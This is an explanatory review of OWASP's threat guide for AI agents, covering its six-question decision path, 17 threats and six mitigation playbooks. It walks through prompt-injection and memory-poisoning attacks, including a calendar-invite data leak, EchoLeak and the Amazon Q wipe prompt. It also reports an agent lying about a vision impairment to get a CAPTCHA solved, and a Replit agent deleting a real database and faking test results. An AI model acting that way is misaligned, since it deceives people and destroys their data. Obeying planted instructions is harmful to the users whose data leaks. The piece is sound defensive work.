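# OWASP's decision path and mitigation playbooks for threats to AI agents

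## Why OWASP wrote a threat guide for AI agents

OWASP's *Agentic AI – Threats and Mitigations* (2025) is a free guide to the security of AI agents, meaning software in which a language model plans steps and carries them out through other programs. Its decision path has six yes-or-no questions about how an agent works, and each "yes" leads to a group of the guide's 17 threats. Each question also has a playbook, which lists controls (measures that prevent, detect or limit a threat). For instance, a team whose agent keeps memories between sessions answers yes to the second question, reads how attackers corrupt stored memories, and finds remedies in the second playbook, such as scanning new memories before the agent saves them.

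The guide's publisher, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), is a non-profit foundation that publishes free security guidance, standards and code. By its own account, OWASP went online on 1 December 2001, became a US non-profit in April 2004 and now has more than 250 local chapters. (The W used to stand for "Web", as in the archived 2019 page *About The Open Web Application Security Project*.) Developers know the foundation mainly for its Top 10 lists, which are short catalogues of the most serious risks in web applications and, later, in applications built on language models. The language-model list grew into the GenAI Security Project. In a February newsletter, OWASP (2025) described the project as a "community driven volunteer effort" with working groups on data security, governance, red teaming and more. Its working group for agents, the Agentic Security Initiative,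 wrote the guide.

### What an agent adds to a chatbot

When an attacker fools a chatbot, the result is bad text that a person still has to act on, whereas a fooled agent may act by itself. John Sotiropoulos, who co-led the initiative when the guide came out, traces the progression from chatbots to agents in his slide deck *Agentic Security* (2026). It starts with consumer chatbots that have little connection to anything else, then moves to company chatbots that look things up in internal documents, single agents, systems in which one agent hands out work to others, and finally agents that find and use third parties' tools and agents over the internet.

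Four capabilities matter for what follows. Planning comes first because it lets the language model choose the order of operations, which a developer fixes in ordinary software. The model splits a goal into smaller tasks and often reviews its own earlier steps before it picks the next one. OWASP describes a range of systems, from hard-coded workflows, through workflows constrained by code, to fully conversational systems in which the model's reasoning alone determines what happens.

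Memory lets an agent keep information within one run, such as which tools it has called and what they returned, or from one session to the next. Tools let it browse the web, run code, query a database or call an outside service. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting an agent to its tools. The fourth capability is connecting to other agents, and Agent2Agent (A2A) is a similar standard for that.

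Tools also create what security engineers call the confused deputy problem. Suppose an agent can run any query on a company database, but the employee using it may see only part of the data. If the agent does not check who is asking, an attacker with few rights can get the agent to run a query that the attacker could not run directly. The attack succeeds even though every permission works as configured. OWASP attributes the weakness to poor isolation of privileges and to the agent's inability to tell a legitimate request from an instruction that an attacker has slipped in.

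OWASP's list for language-model applications already had an entry in this general area, "excessive agency", which covers applications with more power to act than they need. OWASP thought one entry was not enough. It also expected agents to spread quickly, and its guide cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that a third of enterprise software applications will use agents by 2028.

### Threat modelling and its four questions

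Threat modelling is a structured way of working out what could go wrong in a system and what to do about it, preferably before anyone has built the thing. Shostack + Associates' *The Four Question Framework* likens it to the carpenter's rule "measure twice, cut once". The guide takes its version from a short public statement of principles, the Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, which boils the practice down to four questions. The bar to entry is low: according to Shostack + Associates' *Threat Modeling Quick Start Guide*, anyone who simply asks the four questions is already threat modelling. (Adam Shostack wrote the Manifesto with 14 other specialists.)

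The guide covers the first three questions more fully than the last. To answer "What are we working on?", a team describes its system and compares it with the guide's reference architecture, a generic picture of an agent's parts. The decision path helps with "What can go wrong?" and the playbooks with "What are we going to do about it?" For "Did we do a good enough job?", the guide has only scattered advice to red-team agents (to attack one's own system as a test) and no procedure for judging whether a control has worked.

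### Nine weeks from launch to publication

When OWASP announced the initiative on 15 December 2024, it listed roughly one concern for each new capability. Agents that reflect on their results and adapt might get around guardrails. Persistent memory gives attackers a new target, especially when the agent also draws on outside databases and live data. Tools create openings for attack wherever an agent connects to another system. Systems of many agents "challenge our notion of human-in-the loop and how to scale it", where "human in the loop" means that a person must review or approve some of an agent's actions.

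The plan put "particular emphasis" on two of these worries: long-term memory and the scaling of human oversight. A trick played on a chatbot without memory normally ends with the conversation, whereas a false memory can keep influencing an agent for weeks. A group of agents can also produce far more requests in a day than a human reviewer can read.

The decision path includes both concerns, with memory as the second question and human involvement as the fifth. The announcement raised the possibility that long-term memories could help adversarial strategies evolve until safeguards stopped working. In the guide, attackers plant false information in the agent's memory, or the agent's own errors persist there and compound. These threats are narrower, more concrete, and more familiar to a security team.

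OWASP set a tight schedule for two documents, a threat model and a guide to securing agentic systems, with review in January 2025 and publication in February. The threat model, *Agentic AI* (2025), came out on time. On its web page, OWASP dates it 17 February and describes it as the first in a series. The advice on building secure agents came later in a separate publication.

### An architecture instead of a method

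The guide names three threat-modelling methods that security teams already had. STRIDE is a checklist of six kinds of threat whose initials form the name, from spoofing (pretending to be someone else) to elevation of privilege. PASTA, the Process for Attack Simulation and Threat Analysis, takes a team through a series of stages. MAESTRO is newer and examines a system layer by layer. OWASP describes it as a comprehensive extension of STRIDE for agents.

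The guide follows none of these methods, for three reasons. STRIDE and PASTA grew out of traditional software weaknesses, so a team has to extend or translate them before they fit AI. MAESTRO fits AI, but it also covers ordinary machine-learning and application threats, and OWASP wanted to write only about agents. Finally, OWASP says that methods "can impose cognitive barriers, deterring newcomers" from understanding new threats. It cites nothing for this claim, but the claim is plausible because a developer can answer six questions about a familiar system without first learning a method.

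The drawback of a fixed list is that it covers only the threats already on it. A method is a procedure for finding threats, including ones that nobody has written down yet. That may be why OWASP still recommends that teams choose a method to suit their organisation, and refers them to MAESTRO's additions for agents. The initiative followed this advice in a later workshop session on threat modelling, which included MAESTRO and is listed on OWASP's *Agentic Security* page.

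Because of this narrow focus, the guide leaves most ordinary software and language-model flaws to OWASP's other lists, even though agents have those flaws too. For example, it treats weaknesses in retrieval-augmented generation, which looks up documents and adds them to the model's prompt, as a general language-model problem and refers readers to OWASP's Top 10 for language-model applications. The guide calls it "imperative" that teams cover the general threats in their own threat models, so a team that worked through only the six questions would have an incomplete threat model by the guide's own standard.

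What takes the place of a method is the reference architecture. For a single agent it has these parts:

- an application with the agent's functions inside it, which accepts requests in natural language and sometimes images, sound or files;
- one or more language models, on the same machine or elsewhere, that do the reasoning;
- tools and services, which the agent reaches either through its software framework or through function calls that the model writes;
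- supporting storage, including a long-term memory and any collections of documents that the agent searches.

The multi-agent version repeats this pattern across agents that communicate with each other. It may also include a coordinating agent that assigns the work. The agents may specialise. In one of the guide's examples, a coordinator oversees software releases while one agent plans each deployment, another monitors performance and a third handles rollbacks.

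Four of the six questions follow directly from these parts: whether the agent plans its own steps, relies on stored memory, uses tools, or works with other agents. The other two cover authentication and human reviewers, which are not in the written list of components. They concern the links between the parts and the people around them. For example, an agent that books travel for an employee has to prove to the booking service who it is acting for, and someone may have to approve the fare.

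Real systems are seldom divided as neatly as the diagram. OWASP notes that most teams build planning, memory and tool use into one piece of software instead of running them as separate services. Someone using the decision path may therefore find no separate memory component, and has to look at the agent's behavior and ask whether anything it learned yesterday can affect what it does today.

### Authors and reviewers

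The acknowledgements list 39 contributors. Sotiropoulos, then at the consultancy Kainos, and Ron F. Del Rosario of the software company SAP led the work with a core team of twelve. Many of the others came from security vendors such as Palo Alto Networks, CrowdStrike and Zenity, and many from large companies that build or use AI, such as Amazon Web Services, Meta, IBM, Intuit and Commerzbank. Few of the contributors were academics.

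That mix helps because the contributors see agents in use, but some of their employers also earn money by addressing the threats on the list. OWASP calls the project vendor-neutral and says that sponsors get no special role in its governance. A rule about sponsorship cannot stop contributors' jobs from influencing which threats they consider serious. Readers might keep this in mind when a playbook recommends a whole category of monitoring product.

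Seven people reviewed the guide, including Apostol Vassilev, who leads work on adversarial AI at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. Two of the seven, Steve Wilson and Scott Clinton, lead the OWASP project that the initiative belongs to, so only five were outside reviewers. The guide lists the reviewers as individuals with their job titles and carries no endorsement from NIST or the Turing Institute.

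The group has since changed. In January 2026, Sotiropoulos named an expert review board of eleven, with new members from Microsoft, Oracle and Amazon Web Services. In July 2026, OWASP's *Agentic Security Initiative* page listed Del Rosario and Sonu Kumar as the leaders and advertised an open meeting every Monday.

### Versions

The February 2025 edition had 15 threats, numbered T1 to T15 (Torkura, *Agentic AI Threat Modeling*, slides, April 2025). Version 1.1, released in December 2025, raised the total to 17 by adding threats from the protocols that connect agents and from the supply chain, meaning the outside models, code and tools that go into an agent. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, called it a "minor update" to align the guide with the shorter ranked list of agent risks they launched the same day.

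The update left some inconsistencies in version 1.1. One passage still states that the guide introduces no new supply-chain threat because the language-model Top 10 covers the subject, but the table a few pages later includes T17, Supply Chain Compromise. The guide also announces five playbooks but contains six. These inconsistencies don't affect the substance, but the tables are more reliable than the introductory text.

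Version 1.1 appears to be current as of December 2026. No later version was among the newest entries in OWASP's *Resources Library* at the start of that month, or in its *Whitepapers/Guides* listing in mid-November. This evidence is limited because the library has no separate entry for version 1.1 either, even though its entries go back as far as the Top 10 released alongside that version. Another minor revision could also have gone unlisted. A full second edition would probably have been listed, since the library lists the second versions of the initiative's guide to securing agentic applications and its survey of agent security and governance under their new numbers.

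## Six questions that lead from an agent's design to its threats

Each "yes" on the decision path adds a group of threats to the team's list, and a "no" skips that group. The path has no branches, although OWASP also calls it a decision tree. No answer changes which question comes next, so a team could take the questions in any order and end up with the same list. OWASP starts with the individual agent because weaknesses there often contribute to failures across a whole system.

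These are the questions, slightly shortened, with the threats that a "yes" adds:

| Question | Threat | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the agent work out its own steps? | T6 Intent Breaking and Goal Manipulation | An attacker changes the agent's goal or its plan |
| | T7 Misaligned and Deceptive Behaviors | The agent does something harmful or forbidden to reach a goal, and may hide it |
| | T8 Repudiation and Untraceability | Poor records leave nobody able to establish what the agent did, or why |
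| 2. Does it rely on stored memory? | T1 Memory Poisoning | An attacker puts false or malicious information into the agent's memory |
| | T5 Cascading Hallucination Attacks | A falsehood from the model spreads and grows through memory, tools or other agents |
| 3. Does it act through tools, system commands or outside integrations? | T2 Tool Misuse | An attacker tricks the agent into harmful use of tools that it has permission to use |
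| | T3 Privilege Compromise | An attacker exploits badly managed permissions |
| | T4 Resource Overload | An attacker exhausts the agent's computing power, memory or outside services |
| | T11 Unexpected RCE and Code Attacks | An attacker gets the agent to write or run malicious code (RCE is remote code execution) |
| | T16 Insecure Inter-Agent Protocol Abuse | An attacker exploits flaws in protocols such as MCP and A2A |
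| | T17 Supply Chain Compromise | An outside model, library, tool or other component brings in harmful logic |
| 4. Does it rely on authentication? | T9 Identity Spoofing and Impersonation | An attacker poses as a user, agent or service, or steals an agent's identity |
| 5. Does it need human engagement? | T10 Overwhelming Human in the Loop | An attacker overloads reviewers until they stop checking properly |
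| | T15 Human Manipulation | An attacker exploits people's trust in the agent to get them to do something harmful |
| 6. Does it rely on several interacting agents? | T12 Agent Communication Poisoning | An attacker plants false information in messages between agents |
| | T13 Rogue Agents in Multi-Agent Systems | A malicious or compromised agent operates inside the system, beyond normal monitoring |
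| | T14 Human Attacks on Multi-Agent Systems | A person exploits the way agents trust each other and hand over tasks |

Version 1.1 added T16 and T17 under the third question, which now leads to six threats, twice as many as any other. These numbers can be confused with those in the *Threat Taxonomy* for MAESTRO, a layer-by-layer method. *Threat Taxonomy* uses T1 to T15 for OWASP's original threats but T16 to T47 for its own longer catalogue. Including the threat's name alongside "T16" in a security review avoids this confusion.

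OWASP's cheat sheet, the *Agentic Threats Navigator* (2025), covers the same six areas: reasoning, memory, tools, identity, human oversight and interactions between agents. OWASP published it on 6 March 2025, nine months before T16 and T17, so it is better as an introduction than as a checklist.

### Planning and memory

If an agent plans its own steps, an attacker can try to change the plan. This threat, goal manipulation (T6), works because agents do not keep instructions separate from data. In one of OWASP's scenarios, a tool returns output that contains hidden instructions, and the agent treats them as part of its goal and leaks sensitive data. This is indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants text where the agent will read it rather than talking to the agent directly. An attacker can also add small sub-goals one at a time, so that the agent drifts away from its purpose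 while its reasoning still looks logical. If the agent reviews its own work, an attacker can set off a loop of self-analysis that keeps it from acting.

In the guide's main threat table, misaligned behavior (T7) arises from the agent's own reasoning, "without direct malicious input." In one of OWASP's examples, an agent hired a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, by falsely claiming to have a vision impairment. The decision path defines T7 more loosely and includes attackers who use prompt injection, which makes T7 hard to tell from T6. A workable rule is to classify the threat as T6 if an outsider supplied the bad goal, and as T7 if the agent chose a bad way to reach a legitimate goal.

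Untraceability (T8) is more a condition that lets attacks and mistakes go unnoticed than an attack itself. An attacker might exploit weak logging to keep fraudulent payments out of the records. Logging can also fail without an attacker, leaving a company in a regulated industry unable to show that its agent followed the rules. OWASP groups T8 with planning, presumably because an agent may pursue several lines of reasoning and action in parallel, which makes its decisions hard to reconstruct.

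The second question adds memory poisoning (T1). In OWASP's travel example, an attacker repeats a false pricing rule to a booking agent until the agent's memory records chartered flights as free, and then books flights without paying. An attacker can also exploit the limits of an agent's short-term memory by spreading an attempt to gain administrator rights over several sessions, so that the agent never recognises the pattern. When several agents share a memory, one false refund policy can mislead all of them.

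Cascading hallucination (T5) starts from a language model's tendency to produce plausible falsehoods. An agent may save one to memory, later retrieve it as established fact and build on it. In a medical scenario, a false treatment guideline leads to increasingly dangerous recommendations. T5 closely resembles memory poisoning, because an attacker plants the first falsehood in all four of the guide's T5 scenarios, but it differs in that the error then grows.

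### Tools

The third question covers system commands and outside integrations as well as tools, so the answer is "yes" for almost any useful agent. As an example of tool misuse (T2), OWASP describes an attacker who manipulates a booking system's function call to reserve 500 seats instead of one. The agent has permission to book seats, so the call passes an ordinary permission check. The attacker can also chain harmless-looking actions. A customer service agent might look up high-value customers' records, which is part of its job, and then send them out through an automated email system, which may also be part of its job.

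Privilege compromise (T3) concerns the permissions themselves. An attacker might persuade an agent to take on administrator rights, supposedly for troubleshooting, and then use a configuration mistake to keep them. Resource overload (T4) resembles an ordinary denial-of-service attack, except that agents can start tasks on their own and call on other agents, so a few requests may create a lot of work. Code attacks (T11) matter most for agents that write software or manage computer systems. In one scenario, an agent produces infrastructure scripts with hidden commands that extract secrets and turn off logging.

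Protocol abuse (T16) exploits agents' trust in messages and tool descriptions. For example, an attacker could put a misleading description in a shared tool registry, causing another agent to call the tool under false assumptions and leak data. A malicious agent could also exploit missing checks in an A2A exchange to approve deleting data without the user's consent.

OWASP illustrates supply chain compromise (T17) with a real case. An attacker added a prompt to the code repository of Amazon's Q coding agent, with an instruction to wipe the system "to a near-factory state". Amazon unknowingly published the prompt in an update, which affected thousands of developers before anyone caught it. The prompt did not run as intended.

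The guide's other T17 case fits the category less well. A coding agent from the software company Replit created a fake database, deleted the real one and produced false test results to hide the failure. OWASP blames poor separation of test and production systems, tools that ran without a sandbox (an isolated environment), and unvalidated prompts. None of these is a corrupted outside component, and the false test results look more like T7. In his 2026 slides, Sotiropoulos used the same incident to illustrate rogue agents, a category on OWASP's shorter Top 10 list. These categories overlap, so the label a team gives an incident matters little as long as the incident is on the list.

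### Identity, people and other agents

The fourth question leads only to impersonation (T9), but OWASP illustrates it with six scenarios. In the most detailed one, an attacker finds a long-lived access token for a company's agent in badly configured cloud storage. The token lets the attacker act as the agent across several company services without talking to it, which bypasses any safeguards in the conversation. The access lasts until someone revokes or replaces the agent's identity. Other cases involve no stolen credentials. For example, hidden instructions can make an agent with email access send malicious messages in its user's name, and the recipients see a genuine sender.

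Human engagement brings two threats. In T10, people do not trust the agent enough to let it act alone, so an attacker wears them out with too many tasks, false deadlines and complicated decisions until they approve things in a hurry. T15 exploits people's excessive trust in the agent. In OWASP's example, an attacker uses indirect prompt injection to make a business assistant replace a supplier's bank details with the attacker's own, and the user then wires the money. Because the user makes the payment, removing an agent's power to make payments does not remove the risk of a fraudulent one.

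Groups of agents add three more threats. False messages (T12) can slowly distort a joint decision or spread quickly from agent to agent. A rogue agent (T13) may be an impostor or a legitimate agent that an attacker has taken over. In one scenario, a compromised agent in a financial system produces output that carries malicious logic into the reasoning of every agent that reads it. For human attacks on the group (T14), OWASP describes an attacker who keeps passing a request between agents that depend on each other. Each pass raises the request's standing, until the system grants elevated access on the assumption that another agent has already checked it. OWASP's *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025), published two months after the first edition, applies the same set of threats to real multi-agent systems.

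### The company copilot: 14 candidates, 11 threats

One of the example threat models at the end of the guide covers an enterprise copilot, an assistant with access to an employee's email, files and calendar and to internal systems such as customer records. OWASP does not show its answers to the six questions, but most are clear from its description of the copilot. The copilot chains its own actions, keeps memories between sessions, uses tools, acts under the user's identity and works with that user. If it is treated as a single agent, the answer is "yes" to the first five questions and "no" to the sixth. The five corresponding groups contain 3, 2, 6, 1 and 2 threats, 14 in total.

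OWASP's own model of the copilot has 11 threats. It leaves out resource overload (T4), cascading hallucination (T5) and overwhelming the human in the loop (T10), and OWASP does not explain why. Omitting T4 and T10 is easy to defend. A copilot for one employee is probably not a critical service, so overloading it would do limited damage, and that employee has no long queue of approvals for an attacker to flood. Omitting T5 is harder to justify, because a copilot with long-term memory could save its own mistaken summary of a contract and rely on it weeks later.

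The path produces candidate threats, which someone then has to narrow down using their own judgement. The guide has no step for this, no criteria for dropping a threat, and no advice to write down the reason. An experienced security engineer will apply criteria and record reasons out of habit. But OWASP avoided formal methods partly to help newcomers, who may find this the hardest part of the exercise.

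The other two example models also narrow the list. The model of an agent that runs home security cameras lists ten threats. The model of a workflow for employees' expense claims lists nine, even though the workflow appears to involve memory, tools, access roles, human reviewers and several agents, which would make all 17 threats candidates. Neither model includes T16 or T17. OWASP may have judged them irrelevant, but it seems more likely to have updated only the copilot example for version 1.1.

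The copilot's 11 threats are also less separate than they look. For eight of them, OWASP's example starts with indirect prompt injection. The same kind of hidden instruction can:

- corrupt the copilot's memory (T1);
- send private data to the attacker in a calendar invitation (T2);
- replace the user's request with the attacker's (T6);
- leak data while the copilot shows the user a normal summary (T7);
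- trigger actions that no log records (T8);
- alter customer records in the user's name (T9);
- run malicious code (T11);
- trick the user into paying the wrong account (T15).

These eight examples are mostly different consequences of one weakness, which is that the copilot can obey instructions hidden in the material it reads. Making it much less likely to do so would reduce all eight. The other three examples start with a configuration mistake (T3), malformed protocol messages (T16) and a poisoned prompt template from a remote source (T17).

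At least one of these attacks closely resembles a real exploit, EchoLeak. Sotiropoulos says that in EchoLeak a copilot leaked data with the victim's own permissions and without a click. In his variant, an attacker hides an instruction in an email thread. When the user later asks for a summary of the thread, the copilot sends the conversation and earlier attachments outside the company. In the guide's second example for T6, which is almost the same, new instructions sit in the inbox until the user asks for an ordinary summary.

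T16 also fits poorly with a single-agent model. OWASP's examples for it involve coordination messages and shared context, which suggest that the copilot works with other agents. If it does, the answer to the sixth question is "yes" and the number of candidate threats rises to 17, six more than OWASP lists.

### Gaps in the logic of the questions

The gaps described here come from an analysis of the guide's wording, not from tests of the path on real systems. The clearest gap is in the fourth question, about whether the system relies on authentication. Suppose a company sets up an internal agent that takes instructions from anyone who can reach its web address. The team would correctly answer "no" and skip impersonation (T9), even though someone could pose as the finance director without stealing a password. The question therefore excludes the systems most exposed to impersonation. A better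 question would be whether it matters who gives the agent instructions.

Untraceability (T8) has a similar problem because it depends on the first question, whether the agent chooses its own steps. A developer might build an agent that reads an invoice, checks it against an order and pays it, always in that sequence. OWASP counts such a hard-coded workflow as a form of agent. This agent does not choose its own steps, so the path leaves out T8. But like any agent that acts, it needs logs, because a wrong payment would be just as hard to investigate without them.

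Hallucinations can also cascade without stored memory. OWASP notes that false information can grow as agents pass it to one another, yet a group of agents that keeps no memory would answer "no" to the second question and miss T5. The sixth question would still bring in T12, but that threat concerns attackers who tamper with messages, and an honest agent can start a cascade by making a mistake. Supply chain compromise (T17) is also placed too narrowly, since even an agent without tools relies on a model and software libraries that could be compromised.

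T16 is oddly placed, but this does less harm. Its name refers to protocols between agents, yet it falls under tools. Most teams will find it anyway, because a connection to another agent counts as an outside integration. The teams most likely to miss it are those that go straight to the sixth question to study how their agents communicate, because that question leads to T12, T13 and T14 but not to flaws in the protocols.

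Readers can easily close these gaps by reading all 17 threat definitions, whatever their answers. The path saves little reading anyway, because an agent that plans, uses tools and logs in to services already has ten candidate threats, and memory, human involvement and other agents add the remaining seven. The questions are more useful for organising a discussion than for ruling out threats.

Reading everything does not help a team decide what to fix first, however, because the path doesn't rate the likelihood or severity of any threat. It lists a booking error and a wiped computer without ranking them. OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications identifies the main risks for agents in general, and Sotiropoulos and colleagues mention a separate effort to score AI vulnerabilities, but a team still has to estimate how likely and how severe each threat is in its own system.

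OWASP answers such objections by saying that the guide covers only agent-specific threats, and that teams must add general security guidance and a full threat-modelling method. Besides its own lists, OWASP refers readers to MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and to NIST's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Its more recent *Securing Agentic Applications V2* (2026) adds advice on architecture, access controls and testing for people who build and defend agents.

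This answers the objection about authentication fairly well. A system that never checks who is using it has an ordinary security flaw, which a general review should catch. A fuller method can also supply the missing estimates of risk. The reply is weaker for T5 and T8, because OWASP classes both as agent threats and a team would reasonably expect to find them using an agent-specific path.

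## The six playbooks and the controls they group

All six playbooks have the same form. A playbook opens with a goal and the threats it covers. Three steps follow, which OWASP labels proactive, reactive and detective, meaning prevention, response and monitoring. Each step is a list of controls, most of them one or two sentences long. There are 105 controls in all, counting repeats:

| Playbook | Threats covered | Proactive | Reactive | Detective |
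|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reasoning | Goal manipulation (T6), misaligned behavior (T7), untraceability (T8) | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 2. Memory | Memory poisoning (T1), cascading hallucination (T5) | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| 3. Tools and supply chains | Tool misuse (T2), privilege compromise (T3), resource overload (T4), code attacks (T11), protocol abuse (T16), supply chain compromise (T17) | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| 4. Identity and privilege | Privilege compromise (T3), impersonation (T9), protocol abuse (T16) | 7 | 5 | 7 |
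| 5. Human review | Overwhelming the human in the loop (T10), human manipulation (T15) | 7 | 2 | 4 |
| 6. Communication between agents | False messages (T12), rogue agents (T13), human attacks on the group (T14) | 9 | 5 | 6 |

Many of the controls specify a result, such as detecting manipulation, without explaining how to achieve it. Developers get a good checklist but still have a lot of design work to do.

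### Reasoning and memory

Playbook 1 is meant to stop attackers from redirecting an agent. Its central control is "goal consistency validation", which compares the agent's behavior with its intended task. The playbook doesn't give a method for this, but OWASP suggests in its threat table that a second model check the agent and flag large deviations. Suppose a user asks for a summary of the week's email and the agent starts searching for passwords. The second model could block the search because the request doesn't require it. But the second model can also make mistakes, and an attacker who adds small sub-goals one at a time may never trigger a flag.

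The same playbook calls for limits on how far an agent may adjust its own objectives and a count of how often it tries. It also calls for an audit trail that nobody can alter, to counter untraceability. One common way to build such a trail is to put a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous entry into each new one. If an attacker deletes the record of a fraudulent payment from the middle, the fingerprint in the next entry no longer matches the entry before it.

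Playbook 2 has controls that apply before the agent saves a memory and others that apply after. Before a memory is saved, an automated scan looks for anomalies, the system records where the information came from, and another agent or an outside source confirms anything that will last beyond the session. OWASP also asks for "probabilistic truth-checking", which compares new information with trusted sources. In the travel example, a check against the airline's price list would reject the rule that chartered flights are free. The check is much weaker for information that no trusted source covers, such as what a customer supposedly agreed to on the phone.

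Other controls limit the damage if a bad memory gets through. Session isolation keeps one user's conversation out of another's, and retention limits delete old memories that the agent no longer needs. Regular snapshots let a team roll the memory back. If an attacker poisons it on Tuesday and the team finds out on Friday, they can restore Monday's snapshot. This also erases everything useful the agent has learned since Monday, unless the team has tracked sources well enough to remove only the false entries. A rollback doesn't undo actions the agent has already taken, such as booking flights.

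### Tools and identity

Playbook 3 is the longest, with 22 controls. Most of them reduce what a hijacked agent can do, so they can help even when nobody notices the hijacking. The simplest is to limit which tools an agent can use. Others sandbox the tools by running them in an isolated container with capped processing power and memory and no access to sensitive system resources or the wider network. The system resets or destroys the container after each tool call, so malicious code cannot remain there until the next task. OWASP considers this especially important for calls that arrive through MCP or A2A, because they may bypass the screens where users normally give consent. But tools that send email or search the web need a network connection, so a team has to give some of the riskiest tools network access.

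Just-in-time access gives an agent permission to use a tool only when a task requires it, and removes the permission immediately afterwards. This works only if something other than the agent decides what the task requires. Otherwise, a hidden instruction can make the agent ask for the permission, and the agent will get it.

For supply chains, the playbook combines digital signatures on prompts and tool definitions with peer review of changes to them. It also calls for a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of an agent's components, so that a team can quickly check whether it uses a library newly reported as malicious. Signatures alone are not enough. In the Amazon Q case, Amazon itself published the poisoned prompt, which would presumably have carried a valid signature. A reviewer who read the change would have had a better chance of stopping it.

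The system limits resource overload by suspending processes that exceed a set limit. It also adds up consumption across agents, since ten agents can together overload a service even if each stays within its own limit.

Playbook 4 gives each agent a verifiable identity, only the permissions its role needs, and credentials that expire. If an access token lasts only an hour, it has probably expired by the time an attacker finds it in cloud storage. Elevated permissions also expire automatically, and agents may not pass privileges to each other outside workflows that the team has defined in advance. Monitoring addresses the remaining risk, for example by flagging a personnel agent that starts reading finance records.

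These identity controls are mostly standard practice for human accounts, and they are probably the easiest in the guide for an established security team to adopt. However, they only establish who is acting. A hijacked agent still has its genuine identity, so it passes every identity check while following the attacker's instructions.

### People and other agents

Playbook 5 mainly aims to keep reviewers' workload small enough that they can review requests properly. The system approves low-risk actions automatically and ranks the rest by risk, so that reviewers see the most dangerous requests first. It also caps notifications, spreads reviews across several people and gives each reviewer a short explanation of the agent's decision.

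Ranking approval requests by risk should stop one attack in OWASP's model of an expense workflow. The attacker triggers thousands of low-priority requests, and tired reviewers approve large fraudulent payments along with them. In a ranked queue, the large payments would be at the top. The attacker would then have a reason to manipulate the ranking instead, because a fraudulent payment scored as low-risk gets no human review. A team could make this harder by also considering whether an action can be undone, which is usually easier to establish than its risk. If the explanations given to reviewers come from a compromised agent, they may also persuade a reviewer to approve the wrong action.

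In Playbook 6, agents authenticate and encrypt their messages, which makes it hard for an outsider to insert false ones. Several agents have to agree before any of them carries out a high-risk operation. Requiring agreement gives less protection if all the agents run on the same model and read the same poisoned document, since they may all make the same mistake.

If monitoring flags a rogue agent, the system cuts off its network access, revokes its privileges and isolates its memory and message history, since other agents might otherwise continue to use what it wrote. The system then watches for the same agent trying to rejoin under another identity. A false alarm can trigger the same steps against a harmless agent. In the software-release example, isolating the agent that handles rollbacks would leave the company unable to reverse a bad release, so somebody needs the authority to restore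 an agent quickly.

### Tracing one attack: the calendar leak

In its model of the enterprise copilot, OWASP illustrates tool misuse with a data leak through the calendar. In a plausible version, an attacker sends an employee an email with a hidden instruction. When the employee asks the copilot to summarise the inbox, it reads the instruction and follows it. The copilot searches the employee's files for sensitive information, writes what it finds into a meeting description, and invites the attacker, so the calendar service delivers the data with the invitation.

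Researchers have demonstrated closely related attacks on commercial products. In *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), an instruction in a meeting title made Google's Gemini assistant delete events when the user asked about the week's schedule, and the same method could add events. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes GeminiJack, a flaw in Gemini Enterprise that let an attacker extract data just by sharing a document or a calendar invitation.

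Several controls in Playbooks 1, 3 and 4 apply to the calendar leak, but each needs a decision that the guide leaves open:

| Control | Playbook | Effect on the attack | What the team must decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal consistency check | 1 | May block the file search, which a summary of the inbox does not need | How far the copilot may stray from a request |
| Restricted tools | 1 and 3 | Prevents this leak if the copilot cannot invite outsiders | Whether staff can do without that feature |
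| Just-in-time access | 3 | Prevents the invitation if the calendar tool is locked during a summary | What unlocks the tool |
| Detection of suspicious tool sequences | 3 | May reveal a private search followed by an outside invitation | Which sequences count, and whether to block them or only report them |
| Role-based permissions | 4 | Limit what the search can find | Which files the copilot really needs |
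| Execution logs and audit trail | 1 and 3 | Record the search and the invitation | Who reads the records, and how soon |

Restricting the tool is the strongest of these because it does not depend on whether a model detects the attack. If the calendar tool rejects outside guests, the invitation fails even if the attacker has fooled the copilot. Many companies will want exceptions for clients and suppliers, and someone has to keep that list up to date. In ForcedLeak, an attack on Salesforce's agents that *The Promptware Kill Chain* also covers, a domain on the trusted list had expired, so an attacker could buy it for $5 and receive customer data there.

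Playbook 3 requires user approval only for tools with financial, medical or administrative functions, and a calendar invitation does not clearly belong to any of these. To cover invitations, a team would have to extend the rule to anything sent outside the company. The approval screen would also have to show the guest list and the full description, since a user who sees only "Weekly catch-up, Thursday 10:00" will probably click yes.

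Playbook 4 protects the copilot less than its length suggests. The copilot acts with the employee's own permissions in a genuine session, so expiring credentials and multi-factor authentication make little difference. Sotiropoulos draws a similar lesson from the EchoLeak attack in his January 2026 slides, which NIST hosts. He writes that zero trust, the practice of checking every request even from inside the network, "still matters but alone is not enough". He recommends adding least privilege designed for agents, content validation, usage monitoring, and separation of duties. For the copilot, separation of duties might mean preventing the component that reads incoming email from sending anything out.

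The guide doesn't say what the controls cost, which to add first or who should own them. A sensible order would start with the ban on outside guests, which may only take a settings change, and then logging. The goal check can come later because it needs an extra model call for each action it examines and weeks of tuning to reduce false alarms. Each control also needs a named owner, because developers usually control the calendar tool, administrators the permissions and a security team the logs.

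### Overlaps, misleading labels and missing controls

Some mistakes in the playbooks are as trivial as the miscount in their introduction. Playbook 6 cites the fifth question instead of the sixth, and Playbook 2 lists one control twice in a row. The headings of Playbooks 3 and 4 omit protocol abuse (T16), although the overview table assigns it to both and both contain controls for it.

The repetition in Playbook 5 is more serious. Six of its 13 controls are copied word for word from Playbook 1. Some overlap is reasonable in a reference that people may consult one playbook at a time. Privilege management, for example, belongs under both tools and identity. But OWASP's explanation that some controls overlap "due to common security needs" fits Playbook 5 poorly. In the same note, OWASP says Playbook 5 shares memory integrity controls with Playbook 2, but Playbook 5 has no memory controls.

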